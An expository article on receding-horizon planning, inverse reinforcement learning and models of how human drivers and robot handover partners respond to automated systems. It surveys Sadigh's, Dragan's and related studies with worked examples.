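# Short-horizon and receding-horizon models of human drivers and robot collaborators

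## Planning horizons, moving-window planning and inferring rewards

A receding-horizon model of a person assumes that the person plans a short way into the future, takes the first step of the plan, and then plans again. Roboticists use such models to predict what a human driver will do when an automated car changes lanes, or how someone will take a cup from a robot's gripper. The planning method, also called model predictive control, comes from control engineering. Engineers still use it mainly to control machines, and its use as a theory of human behavior is newer. Automated cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way, so they drove defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) approximated the human driver as an optimal planner, so that an automated car could work out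 how its own movements would change the driver's.

If people act to gain reward, their actions are evidence of what they find rewarding, so an observer can try to infer the reward from their behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

### Rewards, features and horizons

These models divide time into steps, commonly a tenth of a second long. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions, headings and speeds of the cars, and each agent takes an action, which for a driver is an amount of steering and acceleration. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a stretch of time. A reward function scores each state and action, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of those scores. Some authors instead use costs, which are negative rewards, but the mathematics is otherwise the same.

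A driver's reward is usually a weighted sum of features, each a single measured quantity. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes it as R = w · φ, where φ is a list of hand-coded features, such as the distance to the lane boundary or to another car, and w lists their weights. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) use features for limits on steering and acceleration and for staying on the road and near the lane center, along with a quadratic term in speed and a bell-shaped penalty around every other vehicle. Such a model represents pushy and timid drivers with the same features but different weights.

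The horizon is how far ahead the planner adds up reward. A planner that uses 5 steps of 0.1 seconds has a horizon of 0.5 seconds and ignores any reward after that. The number of steps has to be given with the step length to show how long the horizon is, since ten steps can last one second or ten seconds.

One way to soften this cut-off is to add a terminal value, an estimate of the reward still to come, at the end of the window. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds up the first few rewards and an estimate of long-term value near the end of the plan, so that even a short window does not produce myopic plans (those that favor near-term reward regardless of later consequences). In a simulated obstacle task, a 5-step window did much better than a 1-step window and ended up level with a 9-step window. In *Human-robot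 interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues use a window of 5 steps, or 0.5 seconds, but add a terminal value from a coarser calculation that reaches several seconds further, so it would be misleading to say that their planner looks only half a second ahead.

The other device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. An immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. These multipliers add up to 1/(1 − γ), which *POMRL* (2022) uses as the effective planning horizon. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the horizon is 10 steps (1 second) at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps (10 seconds) at γ = 0.99.

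### One cycle of receding-horizon planning

Suppose an automated car plans over five steps of 0.1 seconds each. Its sensors measure the current state. An optimizer then searches through sequences of five steering and acceleration commands, using a model of the car's motion to predict where each sequence would lead, and picks the one with the highest total reward, including any terminal value. The car carries out only the first command. After 0.1 seconds, the sensors measure the new state, which will differ somewhat from the predicted one because the road was slick or another driver did something unexpected. The optimizer searches again from that state over a window shifted 0.1 seconds forward, either discarding the four unused commands or using them as its first guess.

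Replanning and planning over a short window are separate ideas, although they are usually combined. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online study in which 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after every target the person reached than when it kept its original plan. Each new plan still ran to the end of the puzzle, so the gain came from replanning and is not evidence for a short horizon.

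*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) treats both the automated car and the human driver as receding-horizon planners with a window of N steps. The car's designers choose its N, and anyone with the code can look it up, whereas the driver's N is a guess about how far ahead the person plans.

### A driver behind a truck

A small example shows how much the guess can matter. A driver behind a slow truck loses 1 unit of reward every second. Overtaking takes 2 seconds, during which the loss continues, and carries a one-off penalty c for effort and risk. Here c = 3 and each step lasts one second.

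Over a horizon of H seconds, a driver who stays behind the truck loses H. One who overtakes loses 2 + c = 5 for any horizon of 2 seconds or more, because the losses stop once the truck is behind. So the driver overtakes only if H exceeds 5. A driver with H = 3 stays, losing 3 rather than 5, and one with H = 10 overtakes, losing 5 rather than 10, even though both have the same dislike of trucks and of overtaking.

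The driver who looks 3 seconds ahead stays behind the truck even when replanning every second, because the comparison is 3 against 5 each time. After a minute, this driver has lost 60 units to avoid losing 5.

A terminal value would make the driver with the 3-second window overtake. Suppose the driver adds 7 units of loss for still being behind the truck at the end of the window, and none for being past it. Staying then costs 3 + 7 = 10, so the driver overtakes, just like the one who looks 10 seconds ahead. Discounting has much the same effect as a hard cut-off. Suppose the one-off cost of overtaking falls at the start. With γ = 0.9 per second, staying behind the truck indefinitely costs 10 and overtaking costs 1 + 0.9 + 3 = 4.9, so the driver overtakes. With γ = 2/3, staying costs 3 and overtaking about 4.7, so the driver stays behind the truck.

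### From rewards to behavior, and back again

Real drivers don't do the same thing every time, and a model in which they always pick the best trajectory would fail at the first slip. The usual repair is noisy rationality, the assumption that trajectories become exponentially more probable as their reward rises:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward)

If staying and overtaking are the only options, the driver with H = 3 compares rewards of −3 and −5. Staying is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely as overtaking, and the driver overtakes about 12% of the time. At H = 10 the rewards are −10 and −5, and the driver overtakes more than 99% of the time. Some versions multiply the reward by a rationality parameter, as Stefansson and colleagues do. A value near zero makes behavior almost random, and a large value makes it almost optimal.

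Read forward, the formula turns a reward function into predicted behavior. IRL reads it backward. In the version that Dragan sets out, the robot starts with a belief about which weights the person might have. It then multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of the observed behavior under that candidate:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(observed trajectory | w)

If a driver keeps leaving large gaps, candidate reward functions that weight distance heavily become more likely relative to the others. The inference can use recorded driving or run during the encounter itself. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) explored both in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*.

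Inferring rewards this way requires a horizon, because the reward inside the exponential is a sum over a window and the sum can't be computed without knowing where the window ends. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) describes classic IRL as two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a reward function, and the inner loop works out the best behavior under it. The outer loop then compares this behavior with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward function. The inner loop is a planner, so it also needs a horizon.

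Strictly speaking, a reward fits the data only in combination with a horizon. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward function as feasible if the demonstrated behavior is optimal under some discount factor. They also point out that many existing IRL algorithms assume the demonstrator's true discount factor or horizon is known. This assumption is reasonable when the demonstrator is a computer program but much harder to defend for a human driver. A driver who stays behind the truck may look only 3 seconds ahead or may dread overtaking, and an observer can't tell which from that behavior.

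### Three reasons for assuming a short horizon

Published models of people often use short horizons, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

**A short window takes less computation.** A driver with five options at each step has 3,125 possible plans over 5 steps and about 95 trillion over 20. Practical optimizers don't list every plan, but their computation still grows with the window, and IRL has to plan again for each reward function it tries. Xu, Gao and Hsu measured the trade-off on a simulated hopping robot whose task lasts 1,000 simulator steps. With a 5-step window, their method improved quickly and then got stuck at a score of about 1,100. With 20 steps, it reached about 3,072. Extending the window to 100 steps raised the score only to about 3,083, and the method needed more than ten times as much simulated experience to settle above 3,000.

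Longer windows can also make performance worse if the planner's predictions are imperfect, because the errors compound. *HaM-World* (2026) tested planners with learned models of the world on four simulated control tasks and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all of them. Going to 20 steps multiplied the computation needed for planning by 3.2 to 4.6, and on three of the four tasks it made performance worse than at the planner's standard setting of 6. These are good reasons for an engineer to choose a short window, but they aren't evidence about people, since even the demonstrations for the hopping robot came from a trained program.

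A short planning horizon may describe what people do. Dragan models people in handovers as greedy, meaning they take a mug in whatever way is comfortable now, even if they will have to change their grip to put it down. This is a psychological claim, so its truth does not depend on the cost of computing.

The argument for a short horizon is often confused with a separate objection to game-theoretic models. Dragan objects to modeling the person as solving a full dynamic game with the robot, in which both sides choose over time and each takes the other's choices into account. Such games are intractable, can have many solutions when the two sides want different things, and are a poor model of everyday decisions. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, agrees that people tend not to play Nash equilibria (sets of plans in which neither side could gain by changing only its own) in day-to-day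 tasks. This objection concerns how deeply people reason about each other, not how far ahead they plan. A driver could look ten seconds ahead and still treat the other car's plan as fixed, so one can accept the objection to games without accepting a short horizon.

A shorter planning horizon guards against overfitting, which means matching the quirks of a small dataset at the expense of the underlying pattern. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu show that a longer horizon makes overfitting easier. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and under their assumptions each state has only one possible best action. As γ approaches 1, almost any pattern of behavior becomes optimal for some reward function, so the learner has far more ways to fit a handful of demonstrations wrongly.

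They prove a two-part upper limit on how much worse the learned behavior can be than the demonstrator's. The first part comes from scarce data. It grows with the learner's γ, through a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and through the number of candidate behaviors, and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second part comes from planning with a smaller γ than the demonstrator's, and it falls to zero when the two match. An intermediate γ balances the two parts best. In tests on four small simulated worlds, the demonstrator's γ was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the learner made the fewest mistakes with a smaller γ at every amount of data tested. As data accumulated, the best γ first dropped sharply and then rose gradually.

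A similar effect occurs when the reward is known but how the world responds to actions is uncertain. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which intermediate discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose as the learned model of the world improved.

The demonstrators in the overfitting experiments looked far ahead, and a short horizon helped only because the learner had too little data. The result therefore doesn't support short-sighted models of people. Faster computers weaken the argument that short horizons save computation, and enough data removes the argument that they prevent overfitting, but only observing people can show how far ahead they look.

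### Where researchers disagree

There are roughly three views on how to model the person. In the short-horizon responder view, a person plans over a brief window and responds optimally to the car's plan, which they take as fixed, while the car chooses its plan with that response in mind. In the longer-horizon game view, drivers look several seconds ahead and account for each other's later choices. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) takes this approach, using the value of the long-horizon game as a terminal cost in the car's short-horizon planner. In the limited-perceiver view, drivers react to what they manage to notice, such as how quickly a gap is closing, and do not add up rewards over any window.

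The disputes are about how badly a wrong horizon distorts the reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers, how many seconds ahead people plan, how well each kind of model predicts recorded traffic, and whether people respond to an automated car as its planner predicts.

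## The driver as a short-horizon planner who responds to the car

A driver who needs to change lanes in heavy traffic often can't wait for a gap, so they drift toward the line and count on someone in the next lane to slow down. An automated car that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles can't do this, because its predictions about them don't depend on its own movements. According to Sadigh's 2017 thesis, such cars typically predict that other drivers will keep their current velocity, follow one of a few known trajectories, or stray from their expected path by a limited amount. Under any of these predictions, the car's movements can't open a gap, so it waits. At an intersection, it waits for the driver on the right to go and has no way to wave that driver through.

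Sadigh and colleagues compared two ways for a car to plan a merge. A car that treated the driver as a moving obstacle planned to merge behind, while one that modeled the driver's response merged ahead, predicting that the driver would brake. The 2018 journal version reports that the second approach was more efficient.

### From a game to a leader and a follower

Sadigh starts with the obvious way to model two drivers who affect each other, which is as a game. The car and the driver both act at every time step, and both can observe positions and speeds. Each has a reward function, which is the only thing hidden from the other.

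Sadigh then chooses not to solve the game, for much the same reasons as Dragan, and adds that no known method could handle continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles.

In the simplified model, the car learns the driver's reward function in advance from recorded driving and treats it as known. The car plans over N steps rather than to the end of the encounter. It also assumes that the driver isn't trying to influence it. The driver extrapolates the car's next N steps from what the car has been doing and chooses the best response to them. Finally, Sadigh sets the extrapolation equal to the car's actual plan. In their work on probing drivers, Sadigh and colleagues say explicitly that they model the person as having access to the car's plan "a priori".

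The result is a leader-follower model, as Sadigh calls it in the later overview. The car commits to a plan and the driver chooses the best response to it. Sadigh concedes that this would fail in adversarial situations, and supporters of game models object that ordinary drivers also resist the car's plan. The claim is only that the model is good enough for everyday driving to help the car interact better with human drivers.

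### Planning through the driver's response

Let x be the current state, u_R the car's next N actions, and u_H the driver's next N actions. R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's total rewards over those N steps. Both depend on what both of them do. The driver's best response to a given plan is

u_H∗(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H∗(x, u_R)).

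The driver's optimization is nested inside the car's, so the car must solve the driver's problem under each candidate plan before it can evaluate that plan. Control engineers call such a system underactuated, because the car directly controls only its own actions and can influence the driver's only through the driver's response to them.

Trying out plans one at a time would be far too slow, so the car needs to know in which direction to improve the plan it has. That direction is the gradient of its reward, and by the chain rule the gradient has two parts:

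dR_R/du_R = (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H∗/∂u_R) + ∂R_R/∂u_R

The first part is what the car gains because the driver responds to a change in its actions, and the second is what it gains directly from that change. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles has only the second part.

Most of these terms are easy to compute, since the engineer wrote down R_R as a formula. The exception is ∂u_H∗/∂u_R, the change in the driver's best response when the car's plan changes slightly. There is no formula for u_H∗, which comes out of an optimization. Sadigh gets around this by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change of action improves the driver's reward, so the gradient there is zero:

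∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H∗(x, u_R)

This holds for every plan the car might choose. If the car's plan changes a little, the driver's response has to shift by just enough to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H∗/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and solving for the unknown term gives

∂u_H∗/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R).

Both matrices on the right come from the driver's reward function, so the car can compute them.

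Suppose each driver chooses only a speed, h for the person and r for the automated car ahead. The person wants to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the car's speed, so let the person's reward be −(h − 30)² − 3(h − r)². The second derivative with respect to h is −8, and the mixed derivative is 6, so the formula gives 6/8 = 0.75. For every 1 m/s that the car slows, the person slows by 0.75 m/s. Now let the car's reward be −8h − (r − 30)², which increases as the person slows and as the car's own speed gets closer to 30 m/s. Setting the full gradient to zero gives −8 × 0.75 − 2(r − 30) = 0, so the car drives at 27 m/s and the person at 27.75 m/s. Without the response term, both would drive at 30 m/s.

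The trick requires a smooth reward function and a best response that changes smoothly with the car's plan. The driver behind the truck, who either stays or overtakes, doesn't fit this well, because near the tipping point a tiny change in the truck's speed can switch the best response from one maneuver to the other. The gradient describes small adjustments within a maneuver but doesn't show when the driver would switch to the other. Sadigh's optimizer, a standard method called L-BFGS, is also local, so it improves the plan it starts from and may miss a better one of a different kind.

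In each planning cycle, the car starts with an initial plan, solves for the driver's best response, and uses the gradient to improve the plan, repeating the last two steps until the plan stops improving. Replanning after the first action matters because the inner model of the driver is deterministic. The formula Sadigh uses to learn drivers' rewards treats drivers as noisy, but the planner considers only their most probable response. If the car moves over and the driver doesn't brake as predicted, the car can't detect the error until its next measurement.

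### How long the window is, and why

The equations work for any N. Later replications of the method use 5 steps, or half a second if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

Sadigh gives two reasons for a short window besides saving computation. The car's sensors have limited range, so there is little point in planning beyond it. Sadigh also assumes the window is short enough for the driver to extrapolate the car's course.

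This last point makes it much more plausible to assume that the driver knows the car's plan. Suppose the car ahead might brake at 3 meters per second squared or might not brake at all. The two possibilities put it less than 40 centimeters apart after half a second, but 37.5 meters apart after 5 seconds. So a driver who expects the car to carry on as it is will be nearly right over half a second, whatever its plan is, but could be badly wrong over 5 seconds. Lengthening the window would therefore require changing other parts of the model, because a driver can't realistically know the car's plan for the next 5 seconds.

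Sadigh offers no evidence that drivers look only half a second ahead. In discussing the limitations of the merging work, Sadigh says that a car on a real road would need a longer planning horizon.

A half-second window also makes the car's behavior depend heavily on the reward function. A lane change takes several seconds, so no half-second plan contains a whole one. The car still changes lanes if its reward includes a term for closeness to the target lane, because a plan that moves it closer then scores higher than one that doesn't. Influencing people works the same way. To get the car to slow a driver down, Sadigh included a penalty on the square of that driver's speed in the car's reward, so even a slight slowing within the window counted. The car can't plan a maneuver that improves its reward only after the window ends.

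### Learning the driver's reward

All of this assumes that R_H is known, but the car has to obtain it. In Sadigh's thesis, the features for staying on the road and near the lane center are bell-shaped functions of distance, and the speed feature is (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit. Another feature measures whether the car points along the road. The penalty around the other car extends farther along its heading than across it, so being 3 meters behind that car is penalized more than being 3 meters to its side.

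The weights came from recordings of one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes and couldn't react. The recordings therefore show how that person responds to traffic, which the follower model needs, but not whether the person would try to influence a car that does react.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, worked out the method that Sadigh uses to find the weights. (Inverse optimal control is another name for IRL.) It starts from noisy rationality. Written out in full, the probability of the driver's recorded actions u is

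P(u) = exp(R(u)) / ∫ exp(R(ũ)) dũ

where R(u) is the total reward along the resulting path. The trouble is the denominator, which adds up every sequence of actions the driver could have chosen. Computing it exactly takes the repeated planning of classic IRL, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

Levine and Koltun look only at the neighborhood of what the driver did. They approximate the total reward near u by a quadratic:

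R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀK(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the total reward as each action changes, and K is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature. The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a known formula. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The integral disappears and leaves

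log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀK⁻¹g + ½ log|−K| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action values in the sequence and |−K| is the determinant of −K.

Near a peak of the reward, the first term is zero or negative. It is zero when g is zero, meaning that no small adjustment would have improved the driver's reward. If a candidate reward function has a steep slope at the recorded path, the driver passed up an easy gain under that function, which makes it a less plausible candidate.

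The second term favors sharp peaks. On a flat peak, many other paths would have been nearly as good as the recorded one, so the recorded path gets a low probability. Without this term, the learner could set every weight to zero. The slope would then be zero everywhere, and a driver with no preferences would count as a perfect fit to any recording.

The two terms have opposite effects on the estimate, as a one-variable example shows. A driver prefers 30 m/s but drives at 32, and the reward is −(w/2)(v − 30)², where v is the speed and w is the unknown weight on keeping to the preferred speed. At 32 m/s the gradient is −2w and the second derivative is −w, so the first term is −2w and the second is ½ log w. Their sum is highest at w = 0.25. If the driver had kept to 31 m/s, the best estimate would be w = 1. The estimated weight is larger when the driver stays closer to the preferred speed.

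The logarithm exists only if |−K| is positive, but with a bad initial guess at the weights, the reward may curve upward around the recorded path. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature with no slope and a uniform downward curvature, and double its weight until the reward curves downward around every recorded path. They then gradually reduce that weight to zero while the real weights improve. With the car's motion linearized around the recording, the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the path.

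#### What a local method can't see

Because the method examines only small adjustments, it doesn't require the driver to have found the best path overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. In a simulated navigation task with locally good examples like this, their method recovered the right behavior, while earlier methods failed to converge on it no matter how many examples they had. But when the driver does choose a good overall path, the method ignores the information in that choice.

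Local optimality limits which alternatives the driver compares, whereas a short horizon limits how far ahead the driver adds up reward. For the driver behind the truck, following a little closer or farther back is a small adjustment, but overtaking is a distant alternative. The approximation leaves out the comparison with overtaking, so a learner that sees the driver stay behind the truck learns about the preferred gap but almost nothing about the driver's dislike of overtaking.

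In Sadigh's version, the driver's reward is a sum over a horizon of N steps from a starting state, so a longer recording must be split into pieces of N steps. Each piece has its own starting state and takes the other cars' recorded movements as given. The probabilities of separate pieces multiply, so their logarithms add. Thirteen seconds of driving at ten steps a second would make 26 pieces of 5 steps. Within each piece, nothing after the last step counts. If a driver speeds up now to pass someone in four seconds, the learner has to attribute the acceleration to something within the half second, such as a preference for speed.

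Levine and Koltun's formula, by contrast, adds up reward over a whole example, which lasted 13 seconds in their driving test. They used sixteen examples from people driving a simulated car aggressively, evasively or as a tailgater, and compared the paths produced by the learned rewards with held-out recordings. Times are for driving within two car lengths of another vehicle.

| Style | Average speed, learned / human (km/h) | Time close behind, learned / human (s) | Time close in front, learned / human (s) |
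|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

The three learned styles are clearly different and mostly close to the originals, though the learned tailgater drives 18 km/h too slowly. Levine and Koltun used a more flexible reward than a weighted sum of features, so the result is better evidence for the local approximation than for Sadigh's particular reward function or a half-second window.

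### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people with at least two years of driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car's reward resembled the learned human reward, so the car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and making good speed. In the experimental condition, the reward had an extra term for something the person should do. The optimizer found the car's maneuvers without anyone programming them.

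To slow the person down, the car merged in front of them from the next lane. People drove significantly slower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). To make the person change lanes, the car moved from its starting position ahead of them in the same lane to straddle two lanes, leaving the third open. People moved further left when the car's reward favored the left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it favored the right (p < 0.001). At an intersection, Sadigh and colleagues found that a car rewarded for letting the person go first backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed first than in the control condition (p < 0.0001).

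The large numbers in these statistics come from repeated measurements on the same ten people, so they are better evidence of a reliable effect in this group than of how drivers in general would react. The effects also fell short of the model's predictions. Sadigh plotted each group of drivers against a simulated driver who followed the model exactly, and in the slowing-down test the real drivers' behavior changed in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver's.

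The study shows that a planner with this model of people can find maneuvers that influence them. It is weaker evidence for the model itself, because other models also predict that drivers who want to avoid a crash will slow down when a car cuts in front of them. A driver with a 5-second horizon would do so, as would one who simply brakes when the gap closes. Telling these models apart would require comparing their predictions, but this study compared a car programmed to influence people with one that wasn't.

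### Probing the driver

Using a single reward function for all drivers is riskier in some maneuvers than in others. Merging ahead of another driver works if that driver brakes, but some won't, and one looking at a phone may not notice the car. The car could observe the driver and update its belief about which kind of driver it is dealing with, using the same Bayesian rule as in offline learning. But if the car stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike, so it learns very little about which kind it is facing.

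Sadigh and colleagues therefore added a term to the car's reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver's type. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when every type is equally likely and zero when one type is certain. For each candidate plan, the car predicts how each type of driver would respond, how that response would change the probabilities it assigns to the types, and how much uncertainty would remain. It then averages the remaining uncertainty over the types, weighted by their current probabilities. The reward still covers collisions and progress, and a hand-tuned weight balances these against the new term.

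Suppose the car's planner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the driver being attentive and 0.5 to the driver being distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the car keeps to its lane, both types of driver carry on and the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. If it nudges toward the driver's lane, suppose an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Seeing the driver brake would raise the probability of "attentive" to 0.82, and seeing no reaction would lower it to 0.11. A planner that uses these response probabilities predicts an average uncertainty of about 0.6 bits after a nudge. The nudge therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.4 bits on average, and the car makes it if that benefit outweighs the risk and delay.

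To keep the computation manageable, the car chose between just two types of driver, attentive and distracted. Sadigh and colleagues started from the learned reward function and adjusted the weights on avoiding collisions by hand, making them high for the attentive driver and low for the distracted one. This is an odd model of distraction, because someone reading a text message minds crashing as much as other people do but has failed to see the car. The lower weight reproduces the late or missing reaction without its cause, so it is enough to sort drivers into two groups but would predict poorly what happens when the driver looks up.

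The optimization produced three maneuvers. On a highway, the car nudged toward the lane of the driver beside it, or braked lightly in front of a driver behind. At an intersection, it inched forward. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, probing gave a more accurate belief about the driver's type in every case than passive watching, which sometimes got the type wrong.

Sadigh then ran the test on eight people aged 21 to 26. Each person drove both attentively and while distracted by a phone game, with a probing car and with a passive one. Averaged over both kinds of car, the estimated probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing moved the estimate further in the right direction whether drivers were attentive or distracted, and all the differences between the four conditions were significant (p < 0.0001). The car also adapted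 as its estimate changed, moving back into its own lane, braking less, or backing away from the intersection when a distracted driver failed to react.

This study is better evidence for the response model than the first, because the car had to interpret people's reactions correctly as well as provoke them. But it tests only whether the model can distinguish two groups that the experimenters had made as different as possible. It also assumes that a driver's type stays fixed during the encounter, although a distracted driver may put down their phone and start paying attention.

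The car can also use this method to infer a driver's intentions. In a simulated example, it had to infer whether the driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed and shifted away to make room, because only a driver who wanted to merge would then start to move over. The driver finished the merge sooner than with a passive car, even though the car's reward included nothing for helping the driver.

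The experiments also exposed a problem in the car's own reward, which traded off safety against reaching a goal. In some runs, the car came dangerously close to the human driver or left the road, and there were collisions. Sadigh's tests involved one human driver at a time. Sadigh says it isn't clear how to set up the problem with several drivers, each reacting to the others as well as to the car.

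## Collaborators who choose what is best at the moment

In the driving experiments, the car and the driver had different rewards. When a robot hands someone a mug to put on a shelf, its designers can give it the same reward as the person, which is to get the mug onto the shelf without straining an arm. The person may still pursue that reward shortsightedly, by choosing a comfortable grasp that makes it awkward to place the mug on the shelf.

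### Choosing how to hold the mug

Dragan describes a handover study, done with Aaron Bestick and Ruzena Bajcsy, that built this shortsightedness into the robot's planner. The shared reward r is the negative of an ergonomic cost, a number that rises as the person's arm moves into less comfortable positions. At each step, the model assumes that the person picks

u_H∗(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes r(x, u_R, u_H)

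where x is the current state and u_R is what the robot is doing at that step. The robot, by contrast, chooses its actions for the whole task. It picks

the u_R that maximizes R(x, u_R, u_H∗(u_R))

where R adds up r from the handover to the shelf. The nesting is the same as in the car's planner, except that the inner problem covers only one step. In a handover, that step is a single decision about how to grasp the object, so it has no fixed length in seconds. The robot's decision is how to hold the object out.

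In an example with made-up costs, the person can take the mug by its handle or its body, and the robot can hold it with the handle toward the person or turned away.

| Handle faces | Person takes | Cost at handover | Cost at shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward person | Handle | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Toward person | Body | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Away | Handle | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Away | Body | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A robot that assumes a perfect partner offers the handle, expecting the person to take the body for a total discomfort of 4. A shortsighted person takes the handle instead, because the discomfort at the handover is 1 rather than 2, and the total comes to 9. A robot that foresees this choice turns the handle away, so that the body is the most comfortable part to take at the handover, and the total is 5.

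Dragan reports that robots planning this way improved people's performance in handovers, but the overview gives no figures for the improvement.

### Learning what is comfortable

The robot in that study needed to know what people find comfortable, and the researchers had written the cost function by hand. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, worry that such a function could be wrong even for the average person, and that it ignores differences in strength, age and injury. They have the robot learn the cost from how people take things. Their formula is

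C(q) = (q − q∗)ᵀ W (q − q∗)

where q lists the angles of the arm's joints, q∗ is the person's most comfortable position, and W holds a weight for each joint. Suppose the wrist has a weight of 4 and the elbow a weight of 1. Turning the wrist 1 radian (about 57 degrees) away from its comfortable angle then costs 4, and bending the elbow by the same amount costs 1.

The person's choice follows noisy rationality:

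P(q) = exp(−C(q)) / Σ exp(−C(q′))

The sum runs over every arm position q′ in which the person could grasp the object. With the weights above, someone who must either turn the wrist or bend the elbow is e³ (about 20) times as likely to bend the elbow. The robot can list the possible positions, so it can compute the denominator as an ordinary sum, without Levine and Koltun's approximation.

Noise weakens the robot's influence. In the mug example, a shortsighted person who chooses this way takes the more comfortable grasp only 73% of the time. Turning the handle away then lowers the average total from about 7.7 to 6.9, compared with 9 to 5 without noise. The robot would do better to cover the handle with its gripper, so that the person can only hold the body. If the handover still added 3 to the total, the total would be 5 every time.

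The robot can also learn about the person from each handover, so Bestick and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to offer. A passive robot offers whatever it currently estimates will be most comfortable, while an active one, like the car that probes drivers, offers whatever should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations of a two-joint arm and a seven-joint arm, the active robot learned faster, but its handovers were somewhat less comfortable. The passive robot had particular trouble learning the joint weights. With the seven-joint arm, its predictions of new grasps were less accurate after training than before.

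Five people then took bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock from a robot. Each person did five training handovers with the active method, five with the passive method, and sixteen test handovers. The active robot offered only the handlebars, whose two grips are far apart and call for very different arm positions. The passive robot offered only the lock, which was easy to take comfortably either way. After the first two training handovers, the active method predicted people's test choices better, but the passive method soon did as well. Four of the five people preferred the passive robot, although they rated the two robots as equally easy physically. Everyone used the active robot first, so practice may have contributed to that preference. The researchers recorded only which grip each person took and filled in the arm position from an earlier model.

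The study supports the idea that comfort helps predict how people grasp things. It compared two ways of learning a comfort model but didn't test a farsighted model, so it doesn't show that people ignore what comes next.

### A perfect partner, with replanning

A robot can also replan whenever a person departs from the current plan, without modeling the person's shortsightedness. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach in an online route-planning study. The analysis included 196 of the 234 participants; the rest had failed attention checks or run into an experimental error.

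Each puzzle had five or six targets. Either partner could complete some alone, but others needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. Participants clicked on a target and their avatar moved to it. Every robot assumed the person would follow the fastest joint plan. The fixed robot replanned only if it got stuck, the reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a target, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way.

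For half the participants, the predictive robot knew which target they had clicked on. For the rest, it inferred the target from the avatar's curved path, assuming that people are more likely to move toward their target than away from it. It had the wrong target 27% of the time on average.

The reactive robot's team finished a puzzle 0.52 seconds faster on average than the fixed robot's. The predictive robot's team was faster than the reactive robot's by 0.69 seconds when the robot knew the target and by 0.47 seconds when it inferred the target. On seven-point scales covering qualities such as trust and capability, people rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one. They rated the predictive robot above the reactive one by 1.44 points when it knew the target and by 0.91 when it inferred it.

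Participants in an earlier pilot tended to choose nearer targets. Liu and colleagues fitted a noisy-choice model to this tendency and used it to pick puzzles on which the reactive and predictive robots should perform differently. The robots themselves didn't use the model and still assumed a perfect partner. The study can't show how far ahead people plan under pressure, because the clock stopped while participants chose a target, giving them unlimited time to think.

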